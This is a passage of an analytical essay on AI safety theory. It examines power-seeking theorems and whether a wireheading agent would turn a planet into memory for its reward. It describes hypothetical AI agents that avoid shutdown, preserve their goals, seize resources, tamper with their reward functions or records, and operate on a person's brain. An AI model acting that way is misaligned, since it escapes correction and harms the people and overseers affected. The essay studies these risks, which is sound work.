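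Later theorems relax the assumption that the agent is optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extend the approach to decision-makers whose goals can be redirected by changing a parameter, and Krakovna and Kramar (2023) extend it to trained agents. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that such theorems still rely on specific assumptions about goals and situations. In particular, they assume an agent that maximises a discounted sum of rewards or was trained to do so.

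### Power as a wider choice of lotteries

Tarsney replaces the map of states with a decision tree, in which the agent's choices and chance events lead to one of a finite number of final outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function can rank the outcomes in any way. A strategy gives each outcome some probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

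Tarsney represents ignorance about the goal by drawing the utility function at random under three conditions. First, swapping the utilities of two outcomes doesn't change how likely a function is. Second, the draw doesn't rule out any part of the space of utility functions. Third, the draw has no chance of producing an agent that values all outcomes equally, since that agent would have no goal. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent.

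Suppose three candidates are standing for mayor. With a small budget, an agent can give any one of them a 40% chance of winning, which leaves the other two with 30% each. With a larger budget, it can give any one of them 60%, which leaves the others with 20% each. If the agent values the three possible winners at 1, 0.5 and 0, its best expected utility is 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55 with the small budget and 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 with the larger one. The larger budget is better whatever the utilities are, unless the agent doesn't care who wins.

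Tarsney calls this form of greater power interiority. The small budget's lotteries all lie strictly inside the range that the larger budget allows, so the agent can improve on any of them in any direction. The paper compares it with three other notions:

| Notion | What greater power consists in | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It has every lottery it had before, and at least one more | Is more likely than not to choose greater power |
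| Interiority | Its old lotteries lie strictly inside the new range | Almost certainly chooses greater power |
| Permuted inclusion | As inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose greater power as less |
| Permuted interiority | As interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | Is more likely than not to choose greater power |

The interiority result also implies that an agent would accept some risk to gain power. In the mayoral race, suppose the agent can get the larger budget only by taking a gamble, and if the gamble fails, the candidate it likes least wins. The agent with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 should take the gamble as long as the chance of failure is below about 21%, because 0.7 × (1 − 0.21) is still slightly more than 0.55.

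Money, energy and computing power seem to fit interiority well, because they help with so many things. Tarsney therefore thinks the result lends some support to resource acquisition as a convergent goal, but calls the link "a bit more tenuous" than the links to survival and information. The result applies only if resources make an agent better at achieving *any* end, which real resources rarely do. Suppose the agent in the mayoral race cares how its candidate wins as well as who wins. The favourite winning without outside money is then a separate outcome, which the agent can't achieve if it takes the larger budget. The larger budget no longer offers every outcome the smaller one did, so neither inclusion nor interiority applies. Tarsney concedes that most choices, if not all, involve trade-offs like this.

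Tarsney proves that no measure that scores every situation for power, and so can rank any two, can predict what random agents will do in every case. In the proof's example, with four candidates, a veto lets the agent strike one off and leaves each of the others with a 1/3 chance of being chosen. A sponsorship lets it raise one candidate's chance to 1/2 and leaves each of the others with 1/6. An agent that would be happy with anyone but one particular candidate gets an expected utility of 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the sponsorship. An agent that wants one particular candidate and considers the rest worthless gets 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the sponsorship. A random agent's likely preference therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common, and we can't infer that from our ignorance of agents' goals.

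An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it has a real chance of near-absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome the agent likes with certainty, so no other position offers higher expected utility, whatever the agent wants. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility. Tarsney expects the results to be more informative about an agent in that position than about one with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and rules out attractive alternatives such as a quiet life. An agent with a chance of near-absolute power might still decline it if pursuing it required large sacrifices or if the agent's prospects without it were already very good.

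As Tarsney defines it, an agent can have near-absolute power without anyone else losing out, so pursuing it need not be catastrophic. For example, if friends ordering a pizza all like the same toppings and would go along with any suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Tarsney expects that agents that want different things and won't defer to each other will be at least partly rivals for power, but leaves the proof to future work.

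### Gallow's random desires

Gallow also draws desires at random but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. The paper's imaginary superintelligence, Sia, has desires about complete histories of the world, which include Sia's own choices. Gallow assumes that every history has the same expected value for Sia, that our uncertainty is symmetric around that value, and that learning how much Sia likes one history gives us no information about how much it likes another.

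If Sia makes a one-off choice between two acts, these assumptions make it equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them is buying a data centre. The goal of getting milk from a shop as fast as possible, one of Gallow's examples, gives Sia no reason to stop to buy hardware. Gallow also argues that falling costs of the kind Bostrom describes don't settle the question, because what counts as a cost depends on what the agent doesn't want. If Sia hates to leave its calculations even for a minute, mining an asteroid is costly to it, however good its machines are.

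With three or more acts available, Sia is more likely to choose some than others. If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution, and one act has a certain result while two others each have two equally likely results, the first act is best about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32%. Averaging over two results makes extreme values less likely, so the first act's expected utility varies more from one possible Sia to another. This makes it more likely to be the best of the three, and also more likely to be the worst. Gallow calls this a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, and sees no reason to think that acquiring resources usually does so.

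A bias towards keeping its present desires comes from a different mechanism. Suppose Sia will later choose between two prizes, and that changing its desires now would make it certain to choose the first one. Changing its desires leads to one possible history, while keeping them leaves two to choose from. The better of two random draws beats a third draw two times out of three, so Sia will probably keep the desires it has. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes this item on Bostrom's list, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.)

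More generally, Sia is biased towards acts that allow more choices later. If a game offers ten prizes, one a day, and ends when Sia takes one, Sia waits on the first day nine times out of ten. This result closely resembles that of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow warns against equating the bias with a drive to survive or gather resources. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Most of the available plans begin with roulette, so Sia is likely to play even though it might die.

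A reader of Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?* commented that none of its models included an action resembling the acquisition of resources or technology, and proposed a model that does. In this model, the world is a long list of numbers, and at each step the agent can change one of them by 0.01. If it first spends a step on better technology, it can make changes of 0.1 from then on. The reader expected most random goals to favour spending the first step on technology.

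Gallow replied that the results cover every decision problem, including this one, and that any two complete plans are equally likely to be the better one. But as the reader pointed out, this doesn't determine how many of the best plans begin with better technology. Gallow's own prize game proves the reader right. Taking the first prize is as likely to beat any given alternative as to lose to it, yet nine out of ten of the best plans begin by waiting.

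Whether the reader's agent would start with technology depends on Gallow's assumption of independence. If the value of each history is a separate random draw and each first action leads to the same number of histories, then each first action is equally likely to begin the best plan, and better technology has no advantage. Technology helps only if similar histories have similar values, so that an agent can tell which direction is better and benefit from moving further that way. The reader assumed a distribution of goals that can have this property. Another commenter on Gallow's draft found independence counterintuitive for histories that share features, which seems right. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like one with a million and one. Gallow therefore hasn't shown that agents with more ordinary goals would be unbiased towards resources. But the reader assumed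 without argument that technology amplifies every action and takes only one step to acquire, which is close to the idealisation that Tarsney calls tenuous.

### From pursuit to catastrophe

Thorstad mainly disputes the inference that agents would pursue power to the point of catastrophe. Turner and colleagues prove a result about avoiding shutdown, but an agent might avoid shutdown without wanting to take control of anything. By power they mean the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent could seek it to benefit humanity or save the whales. An agent that wants to preserve its options might even have reason to leave people alone. Thorstad cites Gallow's point that a world without people could offer an agent fewer options, because there would be fewer others to interact with.

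Another objection concerns the counting itself. Thorstad replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. In the hallway example, suppose Dreamland has ten states and the agent can move freely between them. A very patient agent now has twelve places to settle, ten of them in Dreamland, and the share of deals that favour leaving the real world rises from one in three to five in six. By the theorem's logic, designers could make an agent safe by adding more harmless states to Dreamland.

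One natural answer is that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much the same. An agent that wants paperclips, for example, would value them all at zero. Thorstad has some sympathy for this answer but points out that accepting it means abandoning the counting argument. If ten Dreamland states can count as one, we need to know what the agent cares about before we count any states, including those in the room.

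Thorstad also doubts that permuting rewards can help us predict what a particular agent will do, since an agent maximises its own rewards and not a shuffled version of them. Suppose a person who helps an old lady across the street values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that the helper could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes greatly increases the number of permutations that favour crime, without making the helper any more dangerous. Thorstad argues that a superintelligent system with reasonable training data might likewise be far from having the goals that the permutations give it.

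This is a strong objection to treating permutations as probabilities, but it doesn't show that training makes dangerous goals unlikely. Thorstad's direct evidence on that question includes an exchange in which GPT-4o, now an old model, said it would not give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure. The model could recognise the moral problem, but its answer is weak evidence of what a far more capable agent would do with the means to act. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that both sides should pay more attention to the goals future systems are likely to have. They direct this advice at Gallow too, whose negative results also assume random desires.

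No theorem discussed here establishes that agents would pursue power or resources to a catastrophic degree. Turner and colleagues, and Tarsney, derive power-seeking from assumptions about how goals are distributed and which choices the agent faces. Benson-Tilsen and Soares derive resource-seeking, and in their toy universe even total destruction, by directly assuming that an agent cares little about a region and can gain from it.

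Defenders of the argument can reply that catastrophic pursuit doesn't require an unusually strong desire for power. Thorstad finds the bank robbery unattractive because other values weigh against it. An agent that gave no weight to people would have no such values, so even a modest use for their resources could lead it to take them. If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence*, a web page that accompanies a book on superintelligence, attributes the danger to indifference, not malice. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that AI systems might instead resemble states, which seek power without obliterating every competitor, perhaps because they care at least modestly about people elsewhere. But states also have rivals that can retaliate, and modest concern might not be enough to restrain an AI. The agent in the toy universe could care a little about the human region and still burn all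 of it.

The best reply to Thorstad is that the case for concern doesn't need a claim as strong as catastrophic pursuit, which he defines as the claim that a wide range of agents would *probably* seek power to a disastrous degree. Tarsney remarks that an even chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, and a much smaller chance could justify precautions if the harm was permanent. A sceptic therefore has to show that the danger is very unlikely, and Thorstad's objections to the theorems don't show that. But they do remove one way of estimating the probability. Random goals represent our ignorance about what an agent wants, so we can't use them to calculate how often training produces an agent indifferent to people.

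If an agent values only its stored reward, we already know its goal, so we don't need to consider one drawn at random. We can ask directly whether taking over a planet would help it increase that reward.

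## The argument that a larger stored reward needs a planet of memory

An agent that values only its stored reward could raise that reward by writing to the few bytes that hold it. The forum post *Artificial intelligence wireheading* asks why a superintelligent agent would do anything else. The poster expects such an agent to "brick" itself, that is, to stop responding to commands and lose interest in everything else.

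Other forum users think it might not stop there. In one discussion of wireheading, a commenter reasons that if the integer in the agent's memory is unbounded, the agent has to use all the matter and energy it can get to store the largest possible version of it. A commenter elsewhere imagines an AI that turns the entire universe into a counter for its reward. Yampolskiy gives the universe of memory a single sentence. None of them lays out the steps, but the argument seems to be this:

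1. The agent values the number in its reward record, and the larger the number, the better.
2. The agent can rewrite the record.
3. The number has no fixed maximum.
4. Larger numbers need more memory.
5. So the agent wants all available matter as memory.

### What each extra bit is worth

A record of n bits can hold any whole number from 0 to 2^n − 1. Eight bits reach 255, and 64 bits reach about 1.8 × 10^19. A record of 10^50 bits, roughly one for each atom in the Earth, would reach about 10^(3 × 10^49), a number with some 3 × 10^49 digits. (How many bits a planet could really hold is a question for physics.)

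Each added bit doubles the maximum, so the 65th bit is worth slightly more than the previous 64 put together. An agent that values the number linearly, so that twice the number is twice as good, therefore gains more from each bit than from the one before. In the earlier example of planetary defences, by contrast, each additional planet's worth of material was half as valuable as the one before, and the agent eventually stopped.

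Discounting does little to deter such an agent from delaying its reward to build a longer record. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the agent can either fill its record now or go without reward for 1,000 steps while it builds a longer one. The delay divides the value of all later reward by about 23,000, but 15 extra bits more than make up for that. A delay of a million steps is worthwhile if it adds about 14,500 bits, which is less than two kilobytes.

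One forum post argues that designers could not deter a reward-maximising agent with a threat of punishment, because the agent could take over its reward function and give itself a reward that outweighs any penalty they had set. Storing a reward large enough to outweigh a penalty of 10^100 would take 333 bits.

### Gambling for more bits

Suppose the agent has a full record of n bits and can take a gamble. If the gamble succeeds, the record grows by k bits. If it fails, the agent loses everything and the record stays at 0. With a chance p of success, the gamble has the higher expected value when

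p × (2^(n+k) − 1) > 2^n − 1

which means that p has to be above roughly 2^−k. For ten extra bits, the agent would accept a chance of about one in a thousand. For twenty, it would accept about one in a million.

These odds follow from valuing the number linearly. Other agents could also prefer larger numbers to smaller ones and be much more cautious:

| What the agent values | Gain from a 65th bit | Chance of success it needs to stake 64 bits on getting 128 |
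|---|---|---|
| The number itself | Doubles the value | About 1 in 1.8 × 10^19 |
| The number of bits | Adds 1/64 to the value | 1 in 2 |
| 1 − 2^−n, which never reaches 1 | Adds 2^−65 | All but certain |

All three agents would take extra memory if it were free and safe, but only the one that values the number itself would risk everything for eight more bytes at those odds.

The agent would also accept a hundred gambles in a row, each with a 51% chance of adding one bit to its record and a 49% chance of losing everything. Together, the gambles multiply the expected value of its record by about seven, but the chance that it ends up with anything is about 6 in 10^30.

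*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a person on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them the person dies that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

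Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have one of three unattractive features. In a *reckless* theory, it is better to give up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of something good enough. In a *timid* theory, even an arbitrarily large increase in a payoff sometimes can't make up for a very slight fall in its probability. In a *non-transitive* theory, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

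An agent that maximises expected value is reckless if and only if it places no upper limit on value. If the stored-reward agent values reward linearly, it will give up any record it is certain to have for a probability p of getting one with more than log₂(1/p) extra bits, however small p is. The argument's premises, together with linear valuation, therefore describe a reckless agent. Such gambles don't require a planet of memory, since a record large enough to hold the number on the devil's last ticket would take up about 21 kilobytes.

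### When expected utility breaks down

In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, Paul Christiano proves that unbounded preferences conflict with a principle that looks hard to deny: if we replace every possible result of a lottery with something better, we get a better lottery.

The agent's records can illustrate the proof. Full records of one, two, three and four bits hold 1, 3, 7 and 15. Suppose a lottery has a 1/2 chance of 0, a 1/4 chance of 1, a 1/8 chance of 3, a 1/16 chance of 7, and so on without end. Suppose we then replace the 0 with a coin toss between 0 and 1, the 1 with a coin toss between 0 and 3, the 3 with a coin toss between 0 and 7, and so on. Every replacement is an improvement, because half of the larger number is more than the number it replaces. But the new lottery still has a 1/2 chance of 0, a 1/4 chance of 1, a 1/8 chance of 3, and so on. By the principle,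 the agent would have to prefer this lottery to itself.

Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, reaches a related result about an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. One such hypothesis might be that pressing a certain key fills the record with an enormous number generated by some short program. Let B(x) be the largest number that any of the first x hypotheses predicts for a given action. B grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. De Blanc assumes that the probabilities of the hypotheses stay above some positive computable function, so B grows faster than the probabilities shrink. Infinitely many terms in the sum of probability times utility are then at least 1 in size, so the sum never settles on a value. For this agent, a computable utility function gives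 every action a definite expected utility only if the function is bounded.

If no action has a definite expected utility, the agent can't rank building memory above doing nothing, so the argument doesn't show that the agent would want a planet of memory.

Christiano thinks giving up unbounded utilities is by far the easiest solution. He discusses alternatives, such as ignoring small probabilities or treating all infinitely good prospects as incomparable, but finds them unattractive. Some commenters on his post would keep unbounded utilities but rule out lotteries in which the prizes grow faster than their probabilities shrink. One points out that the theorem doesn't apply if only finitely many outcomes are possible, which might follow from the limits on how densely matter can store data and how large a region we can ever affect.

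That last reply would rescue the memory argument. If the agent is certain that it can never have more than N bits, its reward can't exceed 2^N − 1, and every plan has a definite expected value. The agent would still risk a full record for a one-in-a-million chance of 20 more bits, as long as the total stayed within N. So the argument's third premise has to mean that the agent's goal sets no maximum reward, even though the agent believes that physics limits how much it can get.

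### Access to the record

The premise that the agent can rewrite its record is plausible if the agent is capable enough. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent might use the bug to set the score directly. They also imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and designs its own update to replace its reward function with one that always returns the maximum.

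*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that better-specified rewards can fix the reward hacking seen so far, but that preventing wireheading takes an architecture in which the agent doesn't control its reward signal and can't gain control of it. According to the wireheading post quoted earlier, such safeguards probably wouldn't last, because they would get weaker as the agent became more intelligent.

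The memory argument assumes the agent has more access than wireheading requires. Suppose a program reads the reward from eight bytes at every step. An agent that can write to those bytes can set every bit to 1. If it also fills the next thousand bytes with 1s, its reward stays the same because the program still reads only eight. The agent may also have overwritten something it needed. To benefit from a longer record, it also has to change the program that reads it.

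### Number formats and overflow

Whether the number has a maximum depends partly on its format. The forum user Ryan Beck asked whether an AI that reached the maximum of its number format would be satisfied or would pursue larger numbers. Another user replied that an agent able to change its own architecture would prioritise removing such an arbitrary limit.

The common formats differ in what happens at the top:

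| Format | Largest finite number | Result of going higher | Can it use a planet of memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer, no negatives | 255 | Usually wraps round to 0 | No |
| 64-bit integer, with negatives | About 9.2 × 10^18 | Usually wraps round to about −9.2 × 10^18 | No |
| 64-bit floating point | About 1.8 × 10^308 | Becomes infinity and stays there | No |
| Integer of any length | Whatever fits in memory | Takes up more memory | Yes |

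Wrapping round is called overflow, and it would be disastrous for an agent trying to maximise the number. One forum commenter notes that an agent storing its total reward in a fixed-size integer would eventually have to keep its reward down to prevent overflow.

Floating-point numbers work like scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and others for the exponent. They can represent much larger values than integers of the same size, but with gaps between the large values. Beyond about 9 × 10^15, adding 1 to a 64-bit floating-point number can leave it unchanged, so an agent that raised its reward one unit at a time would get stuck. It could instead write the 64-bit pattern that stands for infinity. The standard rules treat infinity as equal to itself and greater than every finite number, so a planet of extra memory could not produce a higher reward.

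An agent that treated this entry as a truly infinite reward would have a strong reason to write it. Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories are infinity-obsessed, meaning that they rank any chance of an infinite payoff above any guaranteed finite one. An agent that followed such a theory would prefer a tiny chance of writing those 64 bits to the certainty of a planet full of 1s. The entry might also break the agent, because many learning systems subtract the reward they expected from the reward they got, and infinity minus infinity gives a special value called "not a number", which is neither greater nor less than any other value.

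This leaves integers of any length, which Python uses by default. A forum commenter jokes that AI programmers should avoid them as dangerous. The user who answered Beck could still be right that an agent with another format would switch to this one, if the agent's goal is to maximise the number in the record, whatever format the record is in. If the goal is instead to maximise the number in a particular 64-bit field, the agent reaches the maximum by setting all 64 bits to 1.

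### Large numbers with short names

The premise that larger numbers need more memory is true of ordinary binary notation, but other notations can express much larger numbers in the same space. For example, 2↑↑n means a power tower of n twos, so 2↑↑3 is 2^(2^2) = 16 and 2↑↑4 is 2^16 = 65,536. The largest number that fits in 10^50 bits of binary is smaller than 2↑↑6.

A short computer program can represent even larger numbers. BB(6), the sixth busy beaver number, is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine (a simple theoretical computer) with six internal states can take before it stops, starting from a blank tape. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that one contributor to a collaborative project raised the known lower limit on BB(6) in June 2025 and again nine days later. In a comment on *BusyBeaver(6) Is Quite Large* (2025), John Tromp gives the latest machine's result as 2↑↑2↑↑2↑↑9.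 Tromp counts about 4 × 10^14 different six-state machines, so 49 bits are enough to identify any of them.

Tromp adds that in the lambda calculus, another minimal programming language, a 49-bit program can produce a number larger than Graham's number, which is famous as one of the largest numbers to appear in a mathematical proof. A 64-bit record could hold this program.

So if the agent's goal lets a program stand for its output, a few bytes can represent a larger number than a planet of memory filled with binary digits. More memory is still useful, because in any one notation of this kind, longer programs can represent larger numbers, and the largest number that n bits can represent grows faster than any computable function of n. A forum commenter therefore expects someone who wants to store the biggest possible number to get accelerating returns from more memory. The commenter who imagined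 a universe-sized counter specified a busy beaver counter.

An agent that stored its reward as programs would need hardware for more than storage. A program that never stops doesn't define a number, so the agent would want to check that its longest programs stopped, which could take any amount of computing power. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs stop. According to bbchallenge's *TMBR* (2026), a bulletin of busy beaver research, 1,314 six-state machines were still unresolved in January 2026.

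If the agent can also choose its notation, it doesn't need more memory to store a larger reward. It could keep a single bit and decide that a 1 stands for Graham's number, then decide that it stands for Graham's number plus one. No choice is best, because the agent can always pick a larger number without adding hardware. Memory limits the agent only if something fixes the notation, and only the agent's goal could do that.

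### Wanting a number that doesn't fit

A forum commenter raises a dilemma for the whole argument. To decide whether more memory is worth having, the agent must compare its present reward with the reward it would get with more memory. If it can handle only numbers that fit in its existing memory, it can't represent the larger reward, so it can't tell what it would gain. If it has a cleverer way of representing numbers, it could use that for the reward itself and set the reward as high as it liked, without taking over anything.

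The first half of the dilemma describes an ordinary way to build a program. Suppose an agent predicts its future reward as a 64-bit floating-point number. The largest number that fits in a 1,024-bit (128-byte) record is already too large for this format, so the agent's prediction is infinity. Its prediction for a planet-sized record is also infinity, so the two plans tie and the agent has no reason to use more than 128 bytes.

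The commenter considers an agent that reasons more abstractly. It can't predict the number, but it knows the number will be bigger, and it trusts its enlarged future self to agree that the change was an improvement. The commenter objects that the same reasoning could justify a format that includes infinity.

I think the dilemma fails for at least one kind of agent.

An agent can tell that a number with 10^50 binary digits is larger than one with 64 by comparing their lengths, which takes very little memory. The expression "2^(10^50)" in its plans need not count as reward, just as writing "ten million dollars" on paper doesn't make anyone rich. If the agent's goal is a number written out in binary in the record itself, it can plan with compact expressions and still need the memory to store the full number.

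### Which function judges the change

Suppose an agent's present reward function reads a 64-bit record, and the agent could replace it with a function that reads a planet-sized record. The replacement would achieve nothing by the standards of the present function, which ignores everything outside the 64 bits, even though it would be an enormous improvement by the standards of the new one.

Everitt and colleagues express the difference in one subscript. Let S_t be the state of the world at step t, and let Θ_t be the settings of the reward function at that step. A standard reinforcement learning agent planning at step k maximises the sum of

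R(S_t; Θ_t)

over future steps, so it scores each future state with whatever function it will have by then. An agent that follows Schmidhuber's remedy maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k), which scores every future state with the function it has now.

A forum commenter makes the same point with a simple case. Let the agent's present utility function be U₀, and let U₁ be the same function with 1 added to every score. An agent that evaluates changes by the score its future self will report should switch to U₁, even though the switch changes nothing it does, while an agent that evaluates the future by U₀ has no reason to switch. Yampolskiy describes a program that makes this kind of change repeatedly. It raises its reward for the same action from one point to 10, 100 or 1,000,000, and eventually spends all its time on such changes.

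In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) prove what different agents would do if they could modify themselves. Their example is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and can use it to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum on their model's scale of 0 to 1.

They call an agent *hedonistic* if it judges each future step by the utility function it will have then. For this agent, switching to the constant function is optimal, because it gets 1 at every step and no plan can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ). A *realistic* agent judges the future by its present function and takes into account how a modification would change its later behaviour. It sees that a future self with a constant score of 1 would have no reason to play good chess, so it leaves the function alone. Everitt,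 Filan and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally makes only modifications that are harmless by its original standards. (An agent that uses its present function but overlooks the effect on its later behaviour is indifferent to such changes and might damage itself by accident.)

The hedonistic agent in this model needs no extra memory, since the maximum reward of 1 fits in a single bit. If we remove the upper limit, the agent can install a function that always returns 2, 10^100 or any other number it can express, and no choice is best. It runs short of memory only if the functions available to it must write out their results in a fixed notation.

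Brian Tomasik (2014) suggests that many agents might avoid wireheading, some because they don't know how to do it and others because they can see that it would serve their present goals badly. He calls the argument speculative, and it also depends on what those goals are. Everitt, Filan and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't rule out the chess agent altering the chess program to send high rewards for lost games. In standard reinforcement learning, the utility of a history is the last reward received. A realistic agent with that utility function keeps the function but tampers with the reward.

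The same limit applies to Schmidhuber's remedy. Everitt and colleagues show that it removes the incentive to tamper with the reward function only under certain assumptions. One is that the function scores the state of the world and not its own later settings. If the function scores the reward record, which is part of the world, the agent can follow the remedy perfectly and still fill the record with 1s.

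An agent that is unsure which reward function is right raises a further problem. *Pascal's mugging in reward learning* imagines an AI that infers its reward function from a person's behaviour and could operate on the person's brain to change that behaviour. On any sensible view, the operation would override what the person wants, but the AI gives a small probability ε to the hypothesis that the new behaviour reveals what the person wanted all along. If Ω is the most value the AI could get under any reward function it could induce, it operates roughly when εΩ is greater than the value it expects from leaving the person alone. If ε is one in a million, Ω has to be about a million times larger than that expected value, which takes about 20 extra bits. The post suggests rescaling the candidate functions to prevent this, but its author isn't sure that would always work.

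### The agent that would want the planet

The argument holds for an agent whose *present* goal is to maximise the number in its reward record, however that number got there. The goal must specify ordinary binary notation and accept a record of any length, so that the agent gets no credit for the infinity entry or for a short program with a vast output. The agent must be able to extend the record, and its planning must not treat all very large numbers as equal. It must also expect large numbers to be unlikely or physically limited enough for its plans to have definite expected values. If it values the number linearly, each new bit is worth more than all the existing bits combined, and the agent will keep converting matter into memory for as long as the next bit justifies what the agent gives up to add it.

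## The objection that only differences in reward matter

An agent uses rewards to compare its options, so if all the rewards rise together, it makes the same choices as before. An agent able to score 10^100 therefore doesn't necessarily try harder than one able to score 1, though the case for a planet of memory can give that impression. The objection wrongly concludes from this that a larger stored reward can't motivate an agent at all, and that the agent has no use for the memory.

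The point about comparisons is a theorem, at least for tasks that never end. The conclusion about memory holds for some agents but not all, and it is false of the agent that values the integer in its record linearly.

### Multiplying and shifting every reward

Suppose an engineer replaces every reward r with ar + b, where a is positive. The return becomes

(a r_0 + b) + γ(a r_1 + b) + γ²(a r_2 + b) + … = a(r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …) + b(1 + γ + γ² + …)

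If the task never ends and γ is below 1, the last bracket adds up to 1/(1 − γ). A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. If following some policy had an expected return of V, its expected return is now

aV + b/(1 − γ)

Neither a nor b/(1 − γ) depends on the policy, so the policy that had the highest V is still the best. For example, suppose γ is 0.9, and one policy earns 1 at every step while another earns 2. Their returns are 10 and 20. If we multiply every reward by 1,000 and then subtract 5,000, the returns become −40,000 and −30,000. The agent now receives negative reward at every step under either policy, but it still prefers the second.

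The blog post *Optimal value function of shifted rewards* (2020) derives the result for a constant c differently. The value of an action equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action after it. If every reward rises by c and every value by c/(1 − γ), the right-hand side rises by c + γc/(1 − γ) = c/(1 − γ), the same amount as the left-hand side. The shifted values are therefore correct for the shifted rewards.

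The same is true of expected utility. The expected value of aU + b is a times the expected value of U, plus b, so a positive affine transformation of a utility function never changes which gamble an agent prefers.

A transformation that keeps outcomes in the same order can still change an agent's choices. On the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, the commenter Frank_R asked whether any strictly increasing function of utility would do, since its maximum is in the same place. Vanessa Kosoy answered that it would not, because it changes expected values. For example, a longer full memory record also holds a larger number, so ranking full records by length or by number gives the same order. But an agent that values the number would risk a full 64-bit record for a minute chance of a full 128-bit one, while an agent that values the bits would need at least an even chance. No choice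 of a and b turns one agent's reward into the other's.

### Potential-based shaping

Engineers often add rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal. Some of these additions leave the optimal policy unchanged, as adding a constant to every reward does. Ng, Harada and Russell identify which ones in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999).

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper begin with an example of a carelessly added reward. A bicycle gets a reward of −1 for every move and 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and can do so for ever without reaching the goal. Klassen quotes a 1998 report of a simulated bicycle that behaved similarly, riding in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting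 point.

The repair is to give each state s a potential Φ(s), and to add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. If the potential rises by 3 with each move towards the goal (and γ is 1), a move back now costs an extra 3, and going back and forth loses 2, as it did originally.

The potentials cancel along any route. The agent gains the potential of a state when it enters and loses the same amount, equally discounted, when it leaves. After T steps, the original return has changed by

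γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

The agent doesn't choose its starting state s_0. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains, the other term goes to zero as T grows if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount. Adding a constant b to every reward is the special case in which every state has a potential of −b/(1 − γ).

A potential can even depend on the agent's resources. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the potential is 10 for each computer the agent owns. Getting a computer brings an extra reward of 9, but each later step of owning it reduces the reward by 1. The discounted reductions add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, which cancels the bonus. So a reward function can explicitly reward acquiring computers without making the agent acquire more of them.

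Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environment. Their guarantee covers a potential that stays fixed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews twelve families of methods for adjusting rewards. Many of these methods revise the added reward during training, and the guarantee then needs further conditions.

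### What the objection refutes

Suppose one agent's rewards range from 0 to 1, and another agent's rewards are the same but multiplied by 10^100. The two would accept the same delays, take the same risks and give up the same things. The size of an agent's maximum reward therefore doesn't show how much it will risk or give up to get it.

However, the theorem applies only when every reward changes together. Humphrys, in *3-reward (or more) reward functions*, an appendix to a doctoral thesis, points out that changing only one reward can change the best policy. In an example like his, an agent can either have a good event on each of four steps or skip those and have the best event on the fifth. If the good event has a reward of 1 and γ is 0.9, the four good events are worth 3.44 in total. The best event is discounted to 0.66 of its value, so waiting for it is better only if its reward is above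 about 5.2. Raising that reward alone from 5 to 6 therefore changes the agent's best choice, while multiplying both rewards by a thousand does not.

The stored-reward agent is in the second situation. Lengthening its record to 65 bits would make a higher score possible on the same reward function, without rescaling that function. When the agent compares that score with its current score, the difference is as real as the difference between making a hundred paperclips and making none.

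Rescaling the rewards doesn't make the agent more cautious either. If physics limits its record to N bits, its designers can divide every reward by 2^N − 1 so that none exceeds 1. But this shrinks every difference in reward by the same factor, so the agent will take the same gambles as before. Keeping rewards between 0 and 1 restrains an agent only if the rewards also level off as the record grows, as they do for the agent that values a record of n bits at 1 − 2^−n.

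### Three agents and a wider record

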